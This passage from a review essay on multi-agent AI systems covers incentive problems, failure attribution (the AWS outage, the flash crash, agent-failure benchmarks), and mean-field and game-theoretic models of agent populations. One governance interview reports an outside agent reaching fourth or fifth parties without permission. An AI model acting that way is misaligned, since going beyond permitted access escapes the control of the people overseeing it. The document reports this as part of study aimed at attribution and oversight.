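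Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced, with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders, up to $10 million for research. It states that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor" sudden changes in large groups of agents. The money is for realistic test environments, studies of agent networks, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. The announcement shows that a leading developer takes the problem seriously, but it offers no new evidence that the dangers will occur.

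Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, make the most explicit argument about incentives. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and earn nothing, while ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Similarly, well-behaved agents could lose out to less scrupulous ones. They use the term *unruly swarms* for populations whose behaviour nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately.

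The argument holds only if bad behaviour is rewarded and agents or their owners respond to the rewards. Chen and colleagues designed their game to reward bad behaviour, and the fall in cooperation among the other agents is consistent with their responding to those rewards. But Bariach and Law also assume that there will be "no harbourmaster", meaning no authority to control the agents. This is less certain, because platforms can intervene. On Moltbook, four accounts at one point produced 32 percent of all comments, and Li reports that their share fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened.

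A platform can do this only on its own site. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, therefore expects that a few companies will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between agents on different platforms.

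## Attribution: finding the cause of a joint failure

To settle a dispute between agents on different platforms, someone has to find out which of them caused the damage. *Attribution*, the search for the component or interaction behind a joint outcome, usually relies on a counterfactual test, which counts something as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The test identifies the broken part when there is only one, but if the failure needed several parts to act together, as in the book-price case, it identifies all of them. The same problem arises with entangled models when upgrading one stops their errors from cancelling.

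Timing can make a cause even harder to find. In a *race condition*, the result depends on which of two programs acts first. Each program may work when tested alone, and running both again will usually give the right result.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a race condition set off an outage of more than 14 hours in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the trouble began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans, so the work can continue if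 one copy fails.

Shortly before midnight Pacific time, four things happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began updating addresses, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was now out of date.
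4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

DynamoDB's main address then no longer pointed to any server. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each step made sense on its own. The outage would not have started if the first Enactor had been faster, if it had checked again before overwriting the plan, or if the clean-up had spared plans in use. AWS reasonably calls the race condition the root cause, but a race condition is an interaction between parts rather than a faulty part.

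| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's main address stops working |
| 12:38 am | Engineers trace the fault to DynamoDB's DNS |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages servers stalls |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting that system |
| 5:28 am | The system has all its servers back, but a backlog of network settings remains |
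| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects a problem with the load balancers' health checks |
| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off the automatic removal of capacity |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 pm | Customers can start new virtual machines normally |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

Engineers located the fault in 50 minutes, but a full public explanation took days. Amazon gave a brief summary when it announced the recovery, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025) reported the detailed version on 24 October. Outsiders cannot check that version against Amazon's logs. Still, the case shows that investigators can explain a timing failure quickly when one company owns all the programs and their records.

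### A breakdown that outlasted its trigger

Restoring the addresses at 2:25 am removed the original fault, but 82 percent of the outage was still to come.

Amazon's server manager keeps a *lease* on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired. Existing virtual machines kept running, but customers could not start new ones on servers without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew so many leases at once that requests timed out before it could finish them. It then queued retries, which added to the load. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure.

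A simplified example shows why the manager could not recover by itself. Suppose it handles 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 4,000 servers need leases, the last one waits four minutes and all of them succeed. If 20,000 need leases, only the first 5,000 succeed. The other 15,000 requests expire, and those servers send new ones, which queue behind the expired ones. If the manager takes as long to process an expired request as a live one, it needs 15 minutes to clear the expired requests. By then the new requests have expired too, so the manager stays fully busy without granting another lease.

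If we ignore renewals, emptying the queue and admitting 4,000 servers at a time would solve the problem in 20 minutes. Amazon's engineers did something similar. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted the manager's machines, which cleared the queues.

A *metastable failure* is a breakdown that persists after its trigger is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues described the pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) and called such failures "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". A researcher at the University of New Hampshire compares them to a cereal box, which takes only a small jolt to knock over but more effort to stand up again. The researcher suspected that the Amazon outage was a metastable failure, and the server manager's collapse fits the definition well.

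The next stage is harder to attribute. Once the manager recovered, a backlog of network settings built up, so new machines went into service before they could communicate properly. Health checks on Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, then failed even where the equipment was sound. The system removed healthy machines, restored them when they passed the next check, and removed them again. This extra work slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service. The loop made the damage worse, but its trigger, the delay in network settings, lasted until 10:36 am. Engineers had turned off the automatic switch an hour earlier, so nobody can tell whether the loop would have continued without the trigger.

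The cause therefore depends on which outcome an investigator wants to explain. The race condition explains why DynamoDB became unreachable, but not why the outage lasted 14 hours instead of three. Amazon's planned repairs address both outcomes and include fixing the race condition, limiting how much capacity failed health checks can remove, testing the server manager's recovery, and slowing incoming work when queues grow.

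Metastable failures also occur outside Amazon. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) looks for them in public incident reports from many organisations. Some may be predictable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing theory and simulation to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simple model for the same purpose. In the lease example, an engineer could calculate the threshold in advance, because it is the number of requests the manager can handle before they expire.

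### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators have never agreed on the cause of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day.

The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official report that September. It began with a large investor's program, which started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm Eastern time. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

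High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. By then the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so as prices rose, so its selling was not enough to cause a crash without the market conditions of those few minutes.

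Academic studies stressed other causes:

- Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.
- Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that trading had become increasingly risky for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, in the hours before the crash.
- Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) pointed to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in linked markets together.

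In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said that this had contributed to the crash. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as "spoofing". His plea established what he had done, but no court had to decide whether the crash would have happened anyway. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied the order records and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash.

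More data did not settle the matter because it could not show what the other traders would have done without the selling program or Sarao. The regulators already had records of who made each trade, and Sarao's orders were in the exchange's data all along, but these covered only what traders actually did. Amazon's engineers could answer such questions about the start of their outage by reading the programs' rules. In the market, the rules belonged to thousands of competing firms and people, and nobody could rerun the afternoon to see how they would have traded.

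The explanations are also more compatible than they seem. The selling program may have started the fall, nervous market makers may have left the market fragile, and failing arbitrage may have spread the damage. The explanations differ mainly on how much each factor mattered and whether the crash would have happened without it.

### Which agent, and at which step?

Teams of language-model agents leave transcripts, so researchers can study hundreds of failures rather than just one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures by 127 agent teams. A method must identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

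*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent fetched a ranking at step 12. Another compared the two lists at step 16 and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the team's answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The mistake becomes visible at step 19, but the decisive step is 16. This chain of errors comes from a real run, unlike the hypothetical one in the case for explaining agentic systems as wholes.

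Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. The best original methods, using GPT-4o, named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Their step accuracy was barely better than random guessing, which would have scored about 11.6 percent when calculated in the same way.

Results have since improved a great deal. Deng and colleagues' method maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It identifies the right agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the exact step in 52.7 percent, the best overall result so far. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the most unusual fifth of the steps and had a language model examine them with their immediate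 context. This method reached 72.3 percent for agents and 50.0 percent for steps.

Newer models also do better without such help, but they still do worse on long runs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find the decisive step. The models found it in 43 to 52 percent of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25 to 39 percent of long runs, which averaged 29. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long runs, so each one changes a model's score by nearly four points.

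### Planted errors and natural failures

Scores above 90 percent come from a different kind of test, in which researchers plant one error and therefore know the cause. Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to the original benchmark, consists of such runs. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find decisive steps from a language model's internal activations as the model reads a transcript. They compared it with other methods on planted errors and on natural failures, including those in another benchmark, TraceElephant. The table shows how often each method chose the right step.

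| Method | Planted errors | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | TraceElephant, two agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 26% | 16% | 6% | 13% and 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | 64% | 32% | 19% | 29% and 16% |
| ReCast | 91% | 45% | 33% | 36% and 27% |

ReCast had an advantage on the planted errors because it had trained on similar runs. But GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training and still did at least twice as well on planted errors as on natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with a method based on counts of words and short strings of letters. The method located 90.9 percent of planted errors but only 27.1 percent of the errors in TraceElephant, even with separate training for each benchmark.

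Part of the reason is that the planted-error runs Duan and colleagues used are shorter, averaging about six steps, while TraceElephant's average 27. Planted errors may also leave recognisable wording, since simple word counts find so many of them.

Natural failures may also have no single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled 289 runs disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper concludes that low scores come from benchmarks that accept only one answer, not from weak models. This is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5.6 Luna also missed 36 percent of the planted errors, where researchers knew the cause.

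Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for decisive steps by replaying the database changes made by customer-service agents. They found such a step, meaning an action after which success was no longer possible, in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early, and the point where it stopped was labeled the decisive step by convention. A rule that always names the last step is therefore right 67 to 96 percent of the time on their data, but it does little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

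Their definition is stricter than the one in Who&When, which can count giving up as a decisive error if continuing would have led to success. They also studied single agents serving a simulated customer, not teams. But their result shows that a high score may reflect how people assigned the labels. Researchers should compare each method with simple rules based on position, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend.

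### Running the counterfactual

Most of these methods involve reading a finished transcript and judging what would have happened if one step had been different. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. It recommends restoring the system to a saved point, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the run continue. In the film example, a researcher could correct the list at step 16 and run the rest of the task. If the team still answered five, the omission would not be the whole cause.

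A restored state can differ from the original in ways that comparing restored copies with one another does not reveal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 states in a simulation where tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well removed the differences.

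The task ended with the same result in every case, so the error would not always matter. Exact replay may also be impossible with models that companies run on their own servers. Researchers would then need to run both versions many times and compare their success rates. This is practical for a short task but much harder for agents that have sent emails or made purchases, and it requires access to every agent involved.

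### What companies want, and what experiments could provide

Companies worry about losing track of such chains. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten AI governance practitioners and experts and a survey of 370 executives. One interviewee described a company's agent dealing with an outside agent that could reach a fourth or fifth party without permission. Others wanted an inventory of agents, maps of their connections, and records of the reasoning and permissions behind each action. Of the executives surveyed, 76 percent rated audit trails of agents' logic and sources as critical or highly critical.

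Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and the survey measured what executives want, not how often they fail to trace a problem. Inventories and maps would help investigators list the possible causes. Records of an agent's reasoning would add clues, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp's argument implies that they would not show which step changed the outcome.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, call for controlled experiments on the design of agent teams, covering factors such as the number of agents, how they are organised and how they communicate. Their measure is

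Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S,

where Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best performance of a single agent with the same computing budget. Suppose a five-agent team solves 60 percent of tasks, while one agent with a fifth of the budget solves 50 percent. The team looks better, but if one agent with the full budget solves 62 percent, Γ is 0.97 and teamwork has added nothing. Researchers would change a factor, check whether performance improves, and credit the factor with a real gain from collaboration only if Γ is reliably above 1.

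The fixed budget removes an important source of confusion, but the cut-off at 1 can mislead. The rule rejects a change that raises Γ from 0.80 to 0.95, even though the change clearly helped. It also accepts a change that improves performance only by using more computing power, while Γ falls from 1.3 to 1.1. Comparing Γ before and after each change would avoid both mistakes.

Testing one factor at a time can also miss interactions. Amazon's outage required both a slow Enactor and a clean-up that deleted plans still in use. An engineer who started from a safe system and introduced each weakness separately would have concluded that both were harmless. Finding the danger requires testing them together, but 20 such factors, each present or absent, form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

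## Theories of the whole that leave out most detail of the parts

If a few summary variables determine a system's outcome, researchers don't need to test a million combinations of its components, which would be infeasible. Physicists, for example, predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without tracking individual molecules. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann et al., 2026) describes how physicists have applied similar methods to opinions in human groups since the 1970s.

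### When a summary is enough

The test that Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to cellular automata works for any system. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, writes it for societies of AI agents as

PΦ = Φ̂P.

Here Φ moves every agent forward by one step, P replaces the full state with a summary, and Φ̂ is a simpler rule that moves only the summary forward. If stepping and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then stepping, the coarse-graining *commutes* with the dynamics. In that case, two detailed states with the same summary now must have the same summary at the next step.

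Suppose the summary is the total money that two agents hold. If each agent loses a tenth of its money every month, the total also falls by a tenth, whoever holds it. But if each agent instead pays a $10 fee when it holds more than $100, the current total is not enough to predict the next total. Two agents with $100 each pay nothing, while a pair with the same total split as $200 and $0 pays $10. A forecaster would also have to know how many agents hold more than $100.

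The simplest summary is an average. In a mean-field theory, that is all each agent reacts to.

### A law for following the majority

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied groups of N agents, each holding one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, gave it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The average opinion m is the number of agents with one opinion minus the number with the other, divided by N. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees.

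For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The *majority force* β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When β is 0, each agent is equally likely to choose either option.

Suppose 60 percent of agents hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.65, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is only 0.58, and the majority tends to shrink. An agent's new opinion is tanh(βm) on average, so a large group comes to rest where

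m = tanh(βm).

For small m, tanh(βm) is about βm. If β is below 1, any imbalance shrinks, and m = 0 is the only solution. If β is above 1, small imbalances grow, and two more solutions appear, one for each opinion.

| β | Solutions that attract the group | Share of agents in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0.50 and −0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 and −0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.96 and −0.96 | 98% |
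| 3 | 0.995 and −0.995 | 99.7% |

The theory predicts the size of the majority but not which opinion wins, because that depends on chance early on.

Complete agreement is harder to reach. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters on average. That number is below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full coordination. The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Groups agree quickly when β is above the threshold, but otherwise reach full agreement only by a coincidence that becomes exponentially rarer as the group grows.

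For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The *critical group size* is the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

Itkin repeated the measurement with six models, several of them newer, and found a likely reason for the decline. GPT-4o's β fell with group size when the prompt listed every agent's opinion, but stayed constant when the prompt also stated how many agents held each opinion. The model apparently had trouble identifying a narrow majority from a long list.

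Itkin also concludes that some models have no critical size, including a DeepSeek model whose β stayed near 1.9. But Itkin's threshold is β = 1, above which a lasting majority is possible, whereas De Marzo and colleagues required everyone to agree. At a β of 1.9, about 97 percent of a group of any size would agree, but groups of more than about 45 would rarely become unanimous.

The law also leaves out preferences for particular words, which can decide the outcome, as they did in the naming game. De Marzo and colleagues randomly swapped the names of the opinions to cancel such preferences, and the formula no longer fitted when the names were "yes" and "no". Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is good, and AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* warns that well-coordinated agents can agree on a wrong one.

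### Predicting cascades from single agents

Agents on a social network usually see what their own contacts do, not the average of the whole population. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether measurements of single agents can still predict the outcome. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small language model. A few randomly chosen agents, the *seeds*, began by sharing a political post. The others learned how many of their contacts had shared it and decided whether to share it too. Agents that declined could decide again each time more of their contacts shared it.

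Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights. Two of the three networks linked agents at random, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with an average of five. The third had a few hubs with very many contacts.

The researchers measured the response function f(s, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when s of its k contacts have done so. They ran 200 queries for every combination of s and k, or about two million per post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts is the same in both cases, so the probability does not depend on that fraction alone.

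An agent may get several chances to share. The probability that it has shared by the time s contacts have done so is

F(s, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k))(1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(s, k)).

If the probabilities at one and two sharing contacts are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. The mean-field theory then looks for a consistent value of q, the probability that a contact has shared:

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)A(q).

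Here ρ is the share of seeds, and A(q) is the average of F over how many contacts an agent has and how many of them are likely to have shared. The cascade stops at the smallest solution. As ρ rises, that solution can suddenly disappear and leave only a much larger one, which produces a *tipping point*.

The theory closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points. On the network with hubs, 5.6 to 14.7 percent of agents, depending on the post, had to be seeds for a cascade to reach half the population.

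The prediction failed when Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over different numbers of contacts and kept only the fraction that had shared. On the network with hubs, this version predicted a huge cascade from almost no seeds. Agents with many contacts share at a lower fraction, and the average gave them far too much weight. Contact counts of ten or more made up 94 percent of the average, though only 11 percent of agents had that many contacts. Weighting each count by how common it was did not remove the error.

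The error could also go the other way. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the gun-rights post, shared it 82 percent of the time, but the averaged response put this at 45 percent. The averaged response therefore did not predict a large cascade that happened on the sparsest network. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, no standard correction based on the network alone would work.

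These agents were unusually easy to predict. They had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of f describes everything that affects their decisions. Baumann and Starnini therefore call the agreement between the table and the full simulations "expected". The more informative results are that a short equation could replace the simulation and that a plausible shortcut in the measurement made the equation fail. The study used one small model, one prompt and artificial networks. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. If the agents had memory, each agent's successive decisions would depend on one another, and the formula for F would no longer hold.

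In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Agents with different backgrounds exchanged written arguments about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Some of their contacts were labelled friendly and others unfriendly. The researchers fitted a formula in which an agent's next opinion depends on its background, the question, and the current opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts.

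On new questions, the formula predicted the next opinion with 75 to 86 percent accuracy, on a scale where repeating the current opinion scores 50. A version in which agents reacted only to the overall average scored 54 to 74 percent. When the formula predicted all eight rounds from the initial opinions, accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 percent.

The theory did better at predicting how often each kind of outcome would occur, such as an initial majority losing its lead, with errors averaging three to five percentage points. But when El and colleagues repeated runs with the same agents, question and network, the groups often ended differently, so even a perfect theory could give only probabilities for a particular group.

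### What agents see decides whether averaging works

*Surrogate agents* are simple formulas that replace language models in a simulation. Researchers fit each formula to a few hundred or thousand of a model's answers, which can cost less than a dollar, and then simulate a large population on a laptop. Itkin proposes, as a general rule for surrogate agents, that what each agent sees determines how wrong a theory based on one overall average will be.

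| What each agent sees | Error as the number of agents, N, grows |
|---|---|
| The same figure for the whole population | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√N |
| A figure specific to its community | Levels off, and falls only if there are more communities |
| Only its own contacts | Depends on the network, and may grow |
| Its own slightly wrong version of the overall figure | Shrinks if the response is nearly a straight line, otherwise levels off |

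As an example of the last row, suppose the true figure is 0.5 and each agent's probability of working is the square of the figure it sees. If all agents see 0.5, 25 percent work. If half see 0.4 and half see 0.6, the average figure is still 0.5, but 26 percent work. Adding more agents does not remove this difference.

Itkin tested the rule on formulas for DeepSeek's decisions about spending and working. All five predictions held for spending, but two failed for work, where the response was strongly curved. Itkin worked out the effect of curvature only after seeing this failure, although the calculated error of 0.018 matched the measured one. In a further test, the three main predictions held for 12 of 13 sets of answers from five companies' models. Itkin published the predictions in the same update as the results, so outsiders cannot confirm that the predictions came first.

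The cascade experiment fits the rule, because its agents saw only their own contacts and a theory based on the overall average failed. Adding one variable, the number of contacts, was enough to fix the theory without explaining how Mistral 7B reached its decisions.

Itkin also found that a simulation can reproduce a famous pattern that its agents' decisions do not cause. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, language models decide whether each household works and how much it spends. Researchers often cite it for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. The correlation was −0.918 with the language models and −0.998 when Itkin replaced them with coin tosses. Output in EconAgent is almost exactly proportional to the number of working agents, so the law follows from how the simulation calculates output.

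The simulation's Phillips curve is a better test because it depends on how agents behave. EconAgent's original correlation between unemployment and inflation was −0.62. Surrogates based on DeepSeek's answers gave −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. Related models gave different values, so matching the original figure with one model would prove little.

### Guarantees that need no model of the agents

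Another kind of theory bounds how bad the result can be without predicting what agents will do. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits the idea to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou.

The standard example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same towns. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and spends an hour. If a planner sent half the drivers down each road, the average time would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

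No network does worse if the travel time on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic and a and b are not negative. Let x be the traffic on each road at equilibrium and y the traffic in the best arrangement. Write C for the total time at equilibrium and C* for the best possible total. The proof takes three steps:

1. No driver can save time by switching, so C is at most the sum of y(ax + b) over all roads.
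2. Since (y − x/2)² cannot be negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most C* + C/4.
3. So C ≤ C* + C/4, which gives C ≤ (4/3)C*.

Only the first step concerns the drivers' behaviour, and it does not require an equilibrium. Drivers who use a no-regret algorithm do no worse in the long run than if they had always taken any one route, so the inequality holds on average over time. The bound of 4/3 then applies to their average travel time, even if traffic never settles. Tim Roughgarden showed that every bound with a proof of this general form extends in the same way, as the lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain.

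The limit depends on the game. According to *Learning in Games* (2016), it rises from 4/3 to 2.5 when each driver is large enough to affect traffic alone, as a delivery company might be. It also rises when delays grow more steeply with traffic. If Pigou's narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, the price of anarchy would be about 3.5. It may be much lower in real networks, since *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore. The guarantee for learners also assumes that the same players keep playing with the same preferences. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) notes this assumption and extends the guarantee to preferences that vary at random.

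### When the guarantee is too optimistic

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, found that common learning algorithms can do far worse than the price of anarchy suggests. In their simplest case, two identical roads have travel times proportional to their traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the best arrangement, so the price of anarchy is 1. All drivers adjust their choices with multiplicative weights, using a fixed step size ε. If x is the share of drivers on one road today, tomorrow's share is

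x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − ½))), where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The number a grows with the amount of traffic, N, and with the step size. Piliouras and Yu's competing predictors follow an equation of the same form.

If a is at most 8, traffic settles at an even split. Above 8, nearly every starting point leads to a cycle in which most drivers crowd onto one road, find it slow, and all move to the other. The shares alternate between ½(1 + u) and ½(1 − u), where u is the positive solution of

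u = tanh(au/8).

This is the same equation as for majority-following with β = a/8, although here drivers try to avoid the majority. When a is 12, u is 0.86, and 93 percent of drivers use one road on one day and the other road on the next. The average travel time is 1 + u² times the best possible, which is 74 percent longer in this case. As traffic increases, it approaches twice the best possible. If the roads differ, enough traffic makes the system chaotic.

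Each road still carries exactly half the traffic on average. An analyst who recorded only average traffic would conclude that the drivers had reached the equilibrium and miss the 74 percent increase in travel time.

The cycle does not contradict Roughgarden's theorem, because these drivers have regret. A driver who always took the same road would share it with half the traffic on average, whereas the learners share theirs with 87 percent. Multiplicative weights achieves low regret only if the step size is small enough for the amount of traffic, or shrinks over time. But Chotibut and colleagues show that the chaotic period before the guarantee takes effect can be extremely long when there are many drivers and the steps shrink.

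### Markets as ecosystems

Financial markets contain too many traders to model individually, but many use similar strategies. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) treats each strategy as a species and the money invested in it as that species' population. It builds on Farmer's earlier *Market force, ecology and evolution*, where he proposed mapping which strategies profit from which others.

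The simulated market has one stock, one bond and three strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it seems cheap compared with its expected dividends. Trend followers buy when its price has been rising. Noise traders buy and sell largely at random. The summary variables are the amounts of wealth invested using each strategy, which change with profits and losses.

To describe how strategies affect each other, Scholl and colleagues borrow the *community matrix* from ecology. Its entries are

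Gᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ/∂wⱼ,

the change in strategy i's average return, πᵢ, when strategy j's share of the wealth, wⱼ, rises slightly. Near the point where all three strategies earn the same return, each benefits when another grows. But when value investors hold 55 percent of the wealth, more money in trend following reduces their returns. A description of how two strategies interact is therefore valid only for a particular mix.

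In one simulated 200-year run, the three amounts of wealth explained 79 percent of the variation in how sharply prices moved and 33 percent of the variation in how far they were from the stock's underlying value. Price swings tended to be larger when more money was in trend following and smaller when more was in value investing. The worst turbulence came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. These percentages measure how well a formula fits the run used to create it, not how well it forecasts a new one.

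The wealth of each strategy is hard to forecast because returns are noisy. Scholl and colleagues calculate that it could take about 400 years to confirm that one strategy has a moderately better balance of return and risk than another. Their theory is therefore more useful for warning that a market is fragile now than for forecasting it far ahead. Applying it to a real market would require data on who holds what and who trades with whom, which regulators may be able to get but most researchers cannot.

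### Prediction, explanation, attribution and control

These theories are best at predicting averages, frequencies and tipping points. They can also provide a short explanation, which a full simulation does not. For example, "β is above 1" explains why a lasting majority forms without describing any agent's decisions. It does not explain why a model has that β, and finding out may require examining the model more closely, as when Itkin gave GPT-4o the count of opinions.

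The main weakness of these theories is attribution. A mean-field theory treats agents in the same situation as interchangeable, so it can at most trace a failure to a group, not to a particular agent. Market ecology might show that trend followers had made a market fragile before a crash, but not whose order set off the crash. The cascade theory can show that hubs matter most for the spread of a post, but an investigator would still need records to find out which hub shared it first.

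To control such a system, an operator needs to know whether an intervention changes the agents' responses. A platform could use the measured response function to predict what would happen with fewer seeds or different connections, if the measurements cover the new numbers of contacts. But if it displayed percentages instead of counts, agents might respond differently, and researchers would have to measure the function again. The Lucas critique also applies if the agents learn. The bound on no-regret learners avoids this problem because it holds however they respond, but it only limits the average cost, so an operator cannot use it to predict which outcome will occur.

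## Agent-based simulation and digital twins

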